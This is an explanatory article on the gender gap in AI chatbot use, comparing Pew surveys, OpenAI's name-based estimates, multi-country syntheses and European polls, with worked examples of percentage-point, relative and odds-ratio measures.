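# The gender gap in AI use and in attitudes to AI

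## What the gap is and how it is measured

The gender gap in AI use is the difference between the shares of men and women who use AI, usually chatbots such as ChatGPT. Men took up these tools sooner. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that by February 2026, nearly equal shares of American men and women used a chatbot at least occasionally, but women were still more likely to expect AI to harm them and society.

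Reports on the gender gap in AI often conflate whether people have ever used AI, how regularly they use it, and whether they expect good or harm from it. The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses AI at all, so it counts someone who opens a chatbot twice a year the same as someone who works with one all day. Researchers set different thresholds for regular use. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, a study of British survey data from 2023 and 2024, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) set the threshold at once a week because only about 7% of respondents chose the category above it. They add that weekly use may look modest by 2026. Expectations may not match either measure of use. A woman may use a chatbot every day because her employer wants her to, and still think the technology will do harm. Researchers often summarise a group's expectations as net sentiment, the share with a positive view minus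 the share with a negative one.

### Stating the size of a gap

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of men and 40% of women use AI. There are several correct ways to describe the gap between these two rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap | 50 − 40 | 10 points |
| Relative gap, as a percentage of the women's rate | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | Men are 25% more likely to use AI |
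| Relative gap, as a percentage of the men's rate | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 | Women are 20% less likely to use AI |
| Odds ratio, women to men | (40 ÷ 60) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) = 0.67 | Women's odds are 33% lower |
| Women's share of users, if the population is half female | 40 ÷ (40 + 50) | 44% of users are women |

Odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. Men's odds here are even (50% use AI) and women's are two to three (40% use AI), so women's odds are 33% lower, but women are only 20% less likely to use AI. A reader who takes "33% lower odds" to mean "33% less likely" therefore overstates the difference. The same survey result can be correctly reported as a gap of 10 percentage points or as 33% lower odds.

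The choice of measure matters even more when rates change over time, because one measure can show a gap narrowing while another shows it widening. The standard example is a dispute over income and the early internet. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, reported in 2002 that internet use was growing by 25% a year among people with family incomes under $15,000, against 11% a year among those with $75,000 or more. The poorer group was catching up in relative terms, but the gap in percentage points widened from 45 to 54 between December 1998 and September 2001, as the share online rose from 13.7% to 25.0% in the poorer group and from 58.9% to 78.9% in the richer group. *Figures Don't Lie but, Liars Figure* (2003), a blog's copy of a New York Times report, describes how the sociologist Steven Martin reworked the data as odds. The odds of being online had risen by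 a factor of 2.1 for the poorest families and 2.6 for the most affluent.

Martin favors odds ratios because they give the same answer whether one counts users or non-users. In the invented example, men's odds of using AI are 1.5 times women's, and women's odds of not using it are 1.5 times men's. Simple ratios do not have this property, so the same figures can show one group catching up when users are counted and falling behind when non-users are counted. DiMaggio, Hargittai and colleagues found the argument attractive in their review of research on digital inequality, *From Unequal Access to Differentiated Use*. The drawback of odds ratios is that few people think in odds.

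What counts as use also changes the result. In the same review, DiMaggio and colleagues compared American adults in 2001 on increasingly demanding definitions of use. Women were slightly ahead in using the internet anywhere (56.3% against 55.8%), but men were slightly ahead in using it at home (45.0% against 44.2%) and ahead in using a high-speed connection at home (11.1% against 9.7%). The last gap is only 1.4 points, but men's odds of using a high-speed connection at home were 16% higher because so few people of either sex had one.

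### Surveys and usage records

Most figures on men's and women's use of AI come from surveys that ask people about their own use. The best surveys draw on probability panels, for which pollsters pick home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people they reach to join. Opt-in samples consist of people who volunteered, often through advertisements or websites that pay for answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three samples of each type, covering nearly 30,000 American adults surveyed in 2021, with 28 benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

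The two kinds of sample also have different errors. Probability panels contain too many civically engaged people, and all three overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points. Pew traced much of the error in the opt-in samples to respondents who say yes to almost anything. About 8% of adults in those samples, and 15% of those under 30, answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. If 8% of each sex answered this way in a survey on AI, true rates of 50% and 40% would be measured as 54% and 45%, which overstates both rates and slightly understates the gap.

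Chance also adds error. In a perfectly random sample of 2,500 men and 2,500 women, with rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes is about 3 percentage points either way. If one such survey finds a gap of 2 or 3 points, the true gap could be zero or 5 points.

Surveys that anyone on the web may join can badly mismeasure gender gaps in technology use. Georgia Tech ran a series of them in the 1990s. *Tech Study Shows Continued Growth of Female Internet Users* (1997) reported that women had gone from 5% of users in 1994 to 38.4%. A year later, the tenth survey in the series, GVU (1998), put the figure at 33.6%. Yet Census Bureau interviews from December 1998, which NTIA published, found that women and girls made up 49% of American internet users. The difference remains when only the Georgia Tech survey's American respondents are counted, since women made up only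 about 36% of them. Long-standing users, most of them men, were probably more likely to find the questionnaire and fill it in. Among respondents who had been online for less than a year, 48.5% were women.

Most long-running surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which different people answer the same questions each time. Stephany and Duszynski analysed British data of this kind. Such data can show that the gap between men and women has narrowed, but not which individuals took up AI or changed their minds.

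Usage data do not depend on users' memory or candour, because chatbot companies can see what each account does. However, the companies usually do not know the account holder's sex, so analysts estimate it from first names (name-based inference). Some names belong to both sexes, some users give a false name, and lists of typical names cover some languages poorly. Wrong guesses pull the estimate towards an even split. For example, if analysts misclassify one man in ten and one woman in ten, a true female share of 44% becomes about 45%. Account records also cover only one product, so even if equal numbers of men and women use one chatbot, more men than women may use its competitors.

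Browsing records, which come from software that logs the sites people visit, cover many products at once but often only one device or place. ClickZ's *Men Still Dominate Worldwide Internet Use* reported from such records that in American homes in December 2001, men spent 24% more time online than women, although women online outnumbered men by more than five million. These records leave out use at work, which was more common among women. NTIA's *The Digital Workplace* found that 44.4% of employed women aged 25 and over used the internet or e-mail at work that year, compared with 39.3% of employed men the same age. The home records therefore overstated men's lead in total time online, but the data don't show by how much.

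### Why a gap in "ever used" tends to shrink

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as few non-users remain. According to DiMaggio and colleagues, the leading group therefore seems to pull away while it is on the steep part of the curve, and the other group seems to catch up once the leading group nears the top, even if the other group is simply following the same path later. The table below shows this effect with men's odds of use fixed at 1.5 times women's throughout.

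| Women who use it | Men who use it | Percentage-point gap | Men more likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 | 43% |
| 40% | 50% | 10 | 25% |
| 70% | 78% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 3% |

From the top row to the bottom, the odds ratio stays the same, the percentage-point gap grows and then shrinks, and the relative gap keeps falling.

Asking whether someone has *ever* used a technology makes the gap look even smaller, because people who have stopped using it still count as users. Surveys from 1995 to 2000, which DiMaggio and colleagues cite, found that about 20% of Americans who had ever used the internet no longer did, and these dropouts came disproportionately from groups that had been slower to go online. For such reasons, the political scientists Karen Mossberger, Caroline Tolbert and Ramona McNeal wanted researchers to count daily users instead. *Questioning Digital Citizenship*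 (Greer, 2012) summarises their view that questions about occasional use had led officials to believe the digital divide was closing fast and to dismiss it as a problem of the past.

Some closing gaps are real, though, rather than artefacts of this kind. If the odds ratio falls to one while half the population still doesn't use the technology, the slower group has caught up on that measure, as happened with the internet.

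### Earlier gaps in computer and internet use

According to NTIA, American males and females aged three and over were about equally likely to use a computer by October 1997 (53.8% and 53.3%). In 2001, 62.9% of employed women aged 25 and over used a computer at work, compared with 51.3% of men, because more of the women had office and professional jobs. *Gender Differences in Computer-Related Attitudes and Behavior* (Whitley, 1997) pooled earlier studies and found that males had more positive attitudes to computers than females did and more confidence in their own ability to use them. Most of the differences were small, and they were largest among high-school students.

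The gender gap in internet use was larger at first but closed quickly. In October 1997, 24.3% of American males and 20.2% of females were online, so males had 27% higher odds of being online. The rates were 44.6% and 44.2% by August 2000, and 53.9% and 53.8% in September 2001. Fewer than half of either sex were online when the gap closed, so it cannot have closed because nearly everyone was already online. Although the overall rates were nearly equal, women were more likely than men to be online between the ages of about 20 and 50, and less likely from about 60.

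Differences in how men and women used the internet lasted longer than the gap in who was online. In 1998, 33.5% of men who used the internet at home did tasks for their jobs on it, compared with 24.4% of women, according to NTIA's *Percent of U.S. Persons Using the Internet at Home*. In *Gender and the Internet*, Ono and Zavodny (2003) analysed several surveys from 1997 to 2001, allowing for differences in social and economic background. They found that the gap in who was online had disappeared by 2000, but that women who were online still used the internet less often and less intensively than men.

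Pew Research Center's *How Women and Men Use the Internet* reports that 68% of American men and 66% of women went online by 2005. Among users, 44% of men and 39% of women went online at least several times a day. Women were more likely to use e-mail and look up health information, while men were more likely to read news and financial information. The widest difference was in confidence among people who used search engines, with 54% of men and 40% of women feeling confident as searchers, although 88% of men and 86% of women said they found what they were looking for.

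Hargittai and Shafer (2006) tested that difference in confidence directly. They invited 100 internet users from randomly chosen addresses in a New Jersey county to find eight things online, with no time limit, including a tax form, a used car and a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion. After allowing for age, education, income and experience, they found no significant difference between men and women in the share of tasks completed. Women nevertheless rated their own skill about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale, even when compared with men who had done equally well. No woman called herself an expert, and no man called himself wholly unskilled. Because the sample was small, the task results are also consistent with women completing up to 10 percentage points fewer tasks than men, or up to 3 points more. The self-rating result is firmer, and it is a reason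 for caution about any survey that measures skill by asking people to rate their own.

Men and women also differed in their opinions of the internet, five years after the gap in access had closed. In Pew's surveys, they shared worries about personal risks such as viruses, credit card theft and loss of privacy. But women were more afraid than men that the internet might cause harm on a national or worldwide scale, through crime, child pornography, terrorism and the hacking of government information.

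## The evidence that use has evened out

The gap between the shares of American men and women who use AI chatbots at all has narrowed about as quickly as the gap in internet use did in the late 1990s. Pew's surveys and OpenAI's records of ChatGPT accounts both show this, though OpenAI's records cover the whole world. The two sources are unlikely to share errors, because the surveys rely on people's memories and the analysis of accounts infers gender from first names.

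### Pew's surveys in 2024 and 2026

Pew Research Center found that 39% of American men and 28% of women used chatbots in 2024. By February 2026, when it surveyed 5,119 adults, men's use had risen 11 percentage points to 50% and women's had risen 19 points to 47%.

| Survey | Men | Women | Percentage-point gap | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 1.64 |
| February 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1.13 |

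The odds ratio fell too, so the gap did not narrow merely because few men were left to start using chatbots. If the ratio had stayed at 1.64 while men's rate rose to 50%, women's rate would have reached only 38%. It actually reached 47%, and about half of each sex still did not use chatbots. These are adoption rates, though, and men are still more likely to use a chatbot every day.

Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot, in 2024, to whether they ever use one, in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The old wording therefore tends to give higher rates, so use among all adults has probably grown by more than the measured rise from 33% to 49%.

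The effect of the new wording on the gap depends on whether more men or more women had tried chatbots and stopped. Suppose 6% of men and 3% of women had done so by 2024. Then 33% of men and 25% of women were still using them, and the gap in current use was 8 points rather than 11. The new wording would account for 3 of the 8 points by which the gap seems to have narrowed. If women were more likely to have stopped, the new wording would instead make the narrowing look smaller than it was. That is possible, since the groups that were slow to go online in the 1990s were also more likely to stop using the internet.

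In 2024, Pew also asked the question only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. The published rates are shares of all adults, so Pew counted everyone it did not ask as a non-user. That must be right for nearly all of them, but a few may have used ChatGPT or Copilot without knowing the word "chatbot". The filter probably removed more women than men, because women report having heard less about chatbots, so it may have made the 2024 gap look too wide. The error is probably small. If, for example, the filter removed 24% of men and 32% of women, and one in ten of those removed had used a chatbot, it would have lowered men's rate by 2.4 points and women's by 3.2, widening the gap by 0.8 points.

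### How precise the 3-point gap is

About 2,560 men and 2,560 women took part in the 2026 survey if the sample divided evenly. In a simple random sample, the standard error of the difference between two rates depends on each group's rate and size:

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 2,560 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 2,560) ≈ 0.014

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way.

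The real margin is wider because Pew over-samples some people and then weights the answers to match the population. Some answers therefore count for more than others, which increases the effect of chance. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a margin of 1.6 points for the full sample, while a simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of 1.37 points. If weighting widens the margin on the difference between men and women by the same proportion, that margin is about 3.2 points.

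The survey is therefore consistent with anything from equal rates to a lead of about 6 points for men. Pew Research Center revisited the figures in October 2026 and wrote that men and women were "now equally likely" to say they use chatbots. More exactly, their rates are not distinguishable from equal. The best single estimate is still a 3-point lead for men. If the true rates were equal, a survey like this one would show a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, only about one time in 15. Pooled studies, which combine the results of many surveys, still find men ahead.

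There is less doubt that the gap has narrowed. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin of error, the 8-point fall has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the gap shrank by between 3.5 and 12.5 points, leaving aside the change of wording.

These margins cover only random sampling error. Pew got answers from 87% of the panel members it invited, but the cumulative response rate is 3% once people who declined to join the panel or later left it are included. Weighting can correct for a shortage of young men, for example, but not fully for a shortage of people who dislike technology. If those people are more often women, the survey overstates women's use by more than men's.

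### How OpenAI infers gender from names

OpenAI does not collect its users' gender, so its economists estimate it from first names. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published the first estimates in September 2025 in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which they wrote at OpenAI with the Harvard economist David Deming. In February 2026, OpenAI began publishing regular updates called Signals (OpenAI, 2026). The October 2026 release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

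The Signals data start from a random sample of 100,000 messages a month from accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the sample leaves out deleted conversations and messages from banned users, people who give their age as under 18, and people who have opted out of sharing their messages for model training.

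Next, OpenAI compares first names with public lists that link names to gender. For the 2025 paper, these lists included the US Social Security Administration's annual ranking of baby names, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported. In Signals, a name counts as masculine or feminine only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender, according to the data dictionary OpenAI publishes with the figures. Jordan, for example, does not qualify because many men and many women have that name. In the 2025 paper, the researchers marked names that were ambiguous or missing from the lists as "unknown" and excluded them, Quartz reported.

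OpenAI then calculates each gender's share of the names it could classify. Suppose 39,000 of the 100,000 messages in a month come from people with feminine names, 36,000 from people with masculine names and 25,000 from people whose names OpenAI cannot classify. The published feminine share would be 39,000 ÷ 75,000, or 52%, because the unclassified messages are excluded. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, but this has little effect on a worldwide total.

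The 95% rule keeps wrong guesses rare. Even if the lists misclassified 5% of men and 5% of women, a true female share of 20% would appear as 23%, and one of 52% would still appear as 52%. Such errors may have made the early gap look slightly smaller than it was, but they cannot raise women's share from below half to above it.

The names that OpenAI can't classify are a more serious problem, because the share of women among users with those names may differ from the share among other users. If parents give unisex names to girls more often than to boys, the method leaves out more women than men and understates women's share. Shared accounts can also distort the results, since OpenAI counts a woman's messages as a man's if she uses an account in her husband's name. OpenAI calls the method "simply a best approximation", and Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* says it can indicate broad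 trends but is not a scientifically accurate measure of use by gender.

### From a fifth of users to over half

In ChatGPT's first few months, around 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names, according to a finding by Chatterji and colleagues quoted in the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). A weekly active user is someone who has sent at least one message in the past seven days. The share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

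| Period | Feminine share of classifiable users | Men per 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| First months after the launch in November 2022 | About 20% | About 400 |
| January 2024 | 37% | 170 |
| July 2025 | 52% | 92 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Over half | Under 100 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which also reports that the share of use by people with typically feminine names was still growing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), from the end of June, reports that this group now accounted for most use worldwide.

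Chatterji and colleagues wrote cautiously in their introduction, quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, that the gender gap had "likely narrowed considerably over time, and may have closed completely". OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its product appeals to everyone, and its summary of the paper presents the result as evidence that it is democratising AI. Outside researchers can download the monthly percentages but can't check the names they are based on.

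OpenAI's publications also switch between counting users and counting messages. The 2025 paper's gender figures are shares of weekly active users, while the downloadable Signals files give shares of messages. The two differ if one sex sends more messages per person. Suppose 100 women and 100 men use ChatGPT in a given week, and each woman sends 10 messages and each man 12. Women are then 50% of users but send 45% of messages. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) mixes the two when describing a single chart. The text refers to users, the chart's title to messages and its note to weekly active users.

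But women have overtaken men on both counts. According to the same report on India, messages from people with feminine names began to outnumber those from people with masculine names worldwide in the summer of 2025, and by the time of the report they made up a little more than half. So the even count of users does not include a large group of women who signed up for ChatGPT but hardly use it.

### What the worldwide share leaves out

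To calculate adoption rates from men's and women's shares of users, one has to know how many men and women are in the population and how many people use the product. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. If men and women are equally numerous and the names that OpenAI can classify are typical of the rest, a feminine share of 52% means that about 10.4% of women and 9.6% of men used it. On these assumptions, women's rate was 8% higher than men's, a gap of less than one percentage point.

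The same arithmetic makes Pew's results comparable with OpenAI's. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, adoption rates of 39% for men and 28% for women mean that women made up 42% of American chatbot users in 2024. By 2026 the rates were 50% and 47%, which puts women's share at 48%. The change is smaller than in OpenAI's series, partly because OpenAI's series starts earlier, when ChatGPT was new and most of its users were men.

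OpenAI's records cover only its own product. In the 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 44% of men and 44% of women used ChatGPT, which supports OpenAI's finding of rough parity. But men were more likely to use several of its competitors, including Gemini, so ChatGPT figures alone understate the gender gap in chatbot use in general, at least in the United States.

The records also exclude Codex, OpenAI's own tool for writing software, and the accounts that organisations provide for their staff. OpenAI acknowledges that the data therefore probably understate business and technical use. If more men than women have such accounts, the data understate men's use in particular.

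Excluding coding tools can also change the trend, because programmers who switch to them disappear from the message counts. People with masculine names are more likely to use ChatGPT for technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis. Quartz reported that technical help fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Some of the fall must reflect growth in other uses, but OpenAI thinks its coding tool, Codex, is probably also drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

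As an invented example, suppose men and women each send half of all messages, 12% of messages ask for technical help, and men send two-thirds of those. If technical messages move to other tools until they make up only 5% of the total, women's share of the remaining messages rises from 50% to about 51%, although no woman is using ChatGPT more than before. This effect is far too small to explain how women went from a fifth of users to half, but it could account for much of their narrow lead in messages.

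### Differences between countries

The worldwide total is split almost equally, but some countries have large gaps in one direction or the other. OpenAI lists Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia among the countries where messages from people with feminine names most exceed those from people with masculine names. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali are the countries where use is most concentrated among people with masculine names. The pattern does not simply follow regions, since Namibia and Angola are neighbours with gaps in opposite directions.

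Because the worldwide share is an average over such different countries, it can change even if women's share stays the same in every country. If women are 55% of users in one country and 40% in another, and the two have equal numbers of users, women are 47.5% of the total. If the number of users in the first country then doubles and nothing else changes, women become 50% of the total. OpenAI reports that since July 2023 the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. All five male-dominated countries it lists are on those continents, so growth there may have held women's worldwide share down rather than pushed it up.

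The figures for single countries are also less certain than the worldwide one. OpenAI includes a country only if it can classify the names of at least half the active users, so up to half may be unclassified. If it can classify 51% of a country's users, and 60% of those have masculine names, men could make up anywhere from 31% to 80% of the total, depending on who the other users are.

In India, one of ChatGPT's largest markets, men clearly outnumber women among users. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that just under 60% of users there had typically masculine names and just over 40% had typically feminine ones, and that the gap had narrowed over the previous year. It classified the names using naampy, a dataset of Indian names. If India had equal numbers of men and women, a 60-40 split would mean that men were 50% more likely than women to use ChatGPT.

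Researchers outside OpenAI have found a similar ordering of countries without relying on names. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in four countries for their complete ChatGPT histories and asked their age and gender. Men made up 77% of the participants in India, 76% in Pakistan, 53% in Nigeria and 45% in Brazil.

The men's share in India is much higher than in OpenAI's data, but the participants were not a random sample of users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited them through Clickworker, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, and they think the gender mix probably reflects both who uses that site and who has taken up the technology. Their figures are therefore better evidence of the contrast between Brazil and Pakistan than of any exact percentage. Neither these histories nor OpenAI's records can distinguish women who are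 online and choose not to use ChatGPT from women who have no internet access.

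## The evidence that a gap in use remains

Research that combines surveys from many countries still finds that men use AI more than women. The largest such study, from 2026, puts adoption at 47.8% among men and 39.3% among women. It updates the same group's smaller 2024 study, which was published when few people doubted the gap.

### The 2024 synthesis

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, October 2024) combined 16 studies that had surveyed 100,000 people in 26 countries, including Danish workers, American professionals, postdoctoral scientists and Kenyan entrepreneurs. According to the essay *Are Women Missing Out on AI*, the researchers included every study they found on Google Scholar that recorded both AI use and gender. Women were 24.6% less likely than men to use AI. The one notable exception was a study of American technology workers by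 the consulting firm BCG, in which women's adoption rate was 3% higher than men's, mainly because of senior women in technical roles.

A search of this kind covers only the groups that researchers happened to study, so the result is an average over those groups and doesn't describe the population of any country or of the world. The pattern is still informative, because men used AI more than women in samples that had little else in common.

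The group also used estimates for November 2022 to May 2024 from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Women made up 42% of ChatGPT's users and 42.4% of those of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Their share was lower for the image generator Midjourney (39.6%) and for Anthropic (31.2%), the developer of the chatbot Claude. OpenAI used first names to estimate that women made up 37% of ChatGPT's users in January 2024, so two different methods both found a clear male majority at that time. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* reports that women made up an even smaller share, 27.2%, of people who downloaded the ChatGPT app.

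A later version of the paper covered 18 studies and, according to Emerging Europe's *Mind the AI gender gap*, around 143,000 people. Its conclusions about who used AI apply to the first year and a half after ChatGPT's launch. Most of the narrowing of the gap in the United States and among ChatGPT users came later or was still under way then.

### An equal offer in Kenya

Surveys could show a gap only because fewer women have a suitable phone, an internet connection or an account. To test this, Otis and his co-authors used two field studies in Kenya that each offered men and women the same tool. In one, 640 owners of small businesses got access to an AI business mentor on WhatsApp, and women were 14% less likely than men to ask it for advice. In the other, 17,541 Facebook users got the chance to try ChatGPT, and women were 12% less likely to use it.

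Everyone in the second study was already on Facebook, so a complete lack of internet access cannot explain why fewer women took up the offer. But an equal offer does not guarantee equal access, because a woman who shares a phone with her husband or has less money for mobile data may find it harder to accept. In the Harvard Business School abstract of the 18-study version, Otis and colleagues write that the gap remained when access was "equalized", but in another abstract they write "improved", which fits the tests better.

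The gaps in Kenya were about half as large as the 24.6% in the surveys. This might mean that unequal access accounts for the other half, but the comparison is weak because the surveys covered different people, mostly in other countries, and were about AI in general. The tests do show that some women who had the opportunity to use AI passed it up more often than men did, but they don't show why. Delecourt told Charter that the reason might be that people associate AI with men, but said this was speculation that the paper had not tested.

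### The 2026 synthesis

Cranney, Delecourt and Koning returned to the question in 2026 with *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time*, which drew on 76 sources and more than 100 countries, as Ethier (2026) reports in *Harvard Research*. Among the roughly 319,000 respondents in studies that gave results for both sexes, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used AI, so men were 22% more likely to use it. The relative gap had narrowed over time, but since early 2025 it had stalled at about 16%.

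The new paper also includes web-traffic data for the ten most-visited AI tools. Women spent less time than men using them, and the gap was widening for the most advanced products. The three researchers expect the gap to shrink as people become familiar with AI, but argue that institutional, organisational and social obstacles will stop it from closing on its own.

How researchers combine such studies can affect the result. Suppose one survey covers 800 male and 200 female programmers, and 80% of each sex use AI. A second survey covers 500 men and 500 women from the general public, and 30% of each sex use it. If researchers add the respondents together, 61% of men use AI and 44% of women do, only because a larger share of the men are programmers. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the gap within each study and then averaging the gaps. If the rates of 47.8% and 39.3% come from adding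 respondents together, they may partly reflect which men and women took part.

The stall at 16% also may not mean that the gap stopped narrowing, because the surveys from each period cover different countries. Suppose that in early 2025 the relative gap was 12% in rich countries and 32% in poor ones, and that a fifth of the surveys came from poor countries. The average would be 16%. If the gaps then fell to 8% and 24% while the poor countries' share of surveys rose to half, the average would still be 16%, even though the gap had narrowed in both groups.

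Analysts can also misjudge the trend if they date a survey by when it was published rather than when people were interviewed. Most interviews for the European Working Conditions Survey, for example, took place in the first half of 2024, but an analysis of its AI question appeared only in April 2026. Analysts who treated its result as a 2026 figure would count an old gap as a recent one and could mistake continued narrowing for a stall.

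If the surveys *are* comparable over time, though, the stall in the relative gap is worse for women than it looks, because a relative gap normally shrinks as use grows. Suppose women's adoption rose from 30% to 45% while men stayed 16% more likely than women to use AI. Men's odds of using it would have gone from 25% higher than women's to 33% higher. If the odds ratio had stayed constant, the relative gap would have fallen from 16% to 12%.

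### Two different figures of 22%

The number 22% appears in accounts of both syntheses, which makes it easy to conclude that nothing changed between them. In the 2024 paper, women had 22% lower *odds* of using AI than men, a figure that eWeek attributes to 12 of the 18 studies. In the 2026 paper, the 22% is the relative gap between two adoption rates, as a percentage of the women's rate:

47.8 ÷ 39.3 ≈ 1.22

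The odds for the same two rates are further apart. Men's are 47.8 ÷ 52.2, or 0.92, and women's are 39.3 ÷ 60.7, or 0.65. Women's odds are therefore about 29% lower than men's:

0.65 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.71

If women's odds had been only 22% lower than men's, and men's rate the same, about 41.7% of women would have used AI. The gap would then have been 6 percentage points instead of 8.5, and men would have been 15% more likely than women to have used it.

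The best evidence on the trend is the 2026 paper's own series, in which the relative gap narrowed and then stopped narrowing. The change in the estimate of women's odds, from 22% lower to 29% lower, does not show that the gap grew, because the first figure comes from 12 studies and the second from a much larger and different collection, perhaps combined in another way.

The headline figure in eWeek's article, that women are 20% less likely to use AI, is a third measure. If half of men use AI, 22% lower odds make women only 12% less likely to use it. The two percentages are close only in groups where few people use AI.

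### European surveys

The largest single survey of AI use outside the United States comes from the European Union. According to Our World in Data (2026), national statistical offices questioned around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in 2025, face to face, by telephone or online. They asked whether people had used generative AI in the previous three months to create content such as text, images, programming code or videos. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 35% of men and 30% of women had done so. Men were therefore about 17% more likely than women to have used generative AI, close to the 16% at which the gap has stalled in the 2026 synthesis.

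The sample is too large for chance to explain the difference. A simple random sample of this size, split evenly between the sexes, would give a margin of error on the gap of about 0.3 percentage points. The gap would still be clear if the survey's design made the true margin three times as wide. But the gap is small compared with the differences between age groups. Among people aged 16 to 24, 64% had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

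Although men are ahead in the EU average, women are ahead in some countries. *As AI use surges across the EU* (Pereira and Dumitru, 2026) reports that men used AI more in 21 of 25 EU countries, and women used it more in Estonia, Slovenia, Lithuania and Croatia. Estonia has one of the highest adoption rates in the EU, at 47%, so low interest in AI among the whole population does not explain women's lead there.

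A survey in Italy, where only 20% of people had used generative AI, found a much larger gap than the EU average. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) reports that women's odds of using generative AI were 60% lower than men's, after adjusting for age, education, income and region. The gap grew with age. After further adjustment for experience with other language technologies, women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of the same age to use generative AI, and women aged 65 or over were 17 points less likely. Early internet use in the United States followed a similar pattern, with women behind men mainly at older ages.

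Surveys of workers show whether men use AI more because they have different jobs. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, for which interviewers visited about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. At work, 13.8% of the men and 9.7% of the women used AI, a gap of 4.1 percentage points. Henseke then compared men and women who were increasingly alike:

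| Men and women compared are alike in | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Age, country and whether born abroad | 4.3 points |
| The above, plus education and seniority | 5.6 points |
| The above, plus occupation, computer use and type of tasks | 4.4 points |
| The above, plus industry, workplace size and employment status | 4.0 points |

The gap widens after allowing for education and seniority because the women had more of the qualifications and experience associated with AI use. Differences in occupation and tasks then account for only about one percentage point. Most of the gap is between men and women in the same kind of job, and it is concentrated in the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with many of their tasks. In this group, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. There was no measurable gap in the least exposed fifth,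 where hardly anyone used it.

Henseke also cites a Danish study of 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work. The gap remained between colleagues who did similar tasks in the same workplace. The large number of men in programming and engineering therefore does not fully explain the gap in these early surveys.

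It is less clear whether the gap has lasted. Henseke writes that more recent work by Alexander Bick and colleagues found much smaller gender differences by late 2025, so the 2024 gap may have arisen because women took up AI later than men.

### A lead for women in Ukraine

In a Ukrainian poll from July 2026, 69% of women and 59% of men who were working or studying used AI for their work or studies, according to Finance.ua's *Жінки в Україні використовують ШІ частіше за чоловіків* ("Women in Ukraine use AI more often than men"). The website Slovo i Dilo commissioned the poll and published the results on July 15. The news reports give neither the sample size nor the name of the polling firm. A 10-point lead would be unlikely to arise by chance in a simple random sample of more than about 350 people, but the quality of the sample matters more here than its size.

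The result does not apply to all Ukrainians, because the question excluded people who were neither working nor studying. Other polls give very different estimates of how many Ukrainians use AI. In March 2026, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 63% did not use it at all (Komersant Ukrainian, *27% of Ukrainians regularly use AI, according to a KMIS poll*). Gradus' *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it* found in the same month that 85% used it at least occasionally. Since estimates of total use range from under 40% to 85%, the measured difference between men and women could also depend heavily on whom the pollster reached.

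Women's lead in Ukraine may still be real. It could come from the kinds of jobs women have, as American women's lead in using computers at work did in 2001. The poll does not compare men and women in the same occupation, so it cannot show whether jobs explain the lead.

### Why the estimates differ

Converting the main surveys' results to the same measures removes some of the apparent conflict between them. In the table, the relative gap is how much more likely men are than women to use AI, and the last column gives women's odds of using it relative to men's.

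| Source and date of survey | Men | Women | Percentage-point gap | Relative gap | Women's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henseke, European workers, 2024 | 13.8% | 9.7% | 4.1 | 42% | 33% lower |
| Pew Research Center, US adults, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 39% | 39% lower |
| Eurostat, EU residents, 2025 | 35% | 30% | 5 | 17% | 20% lower |
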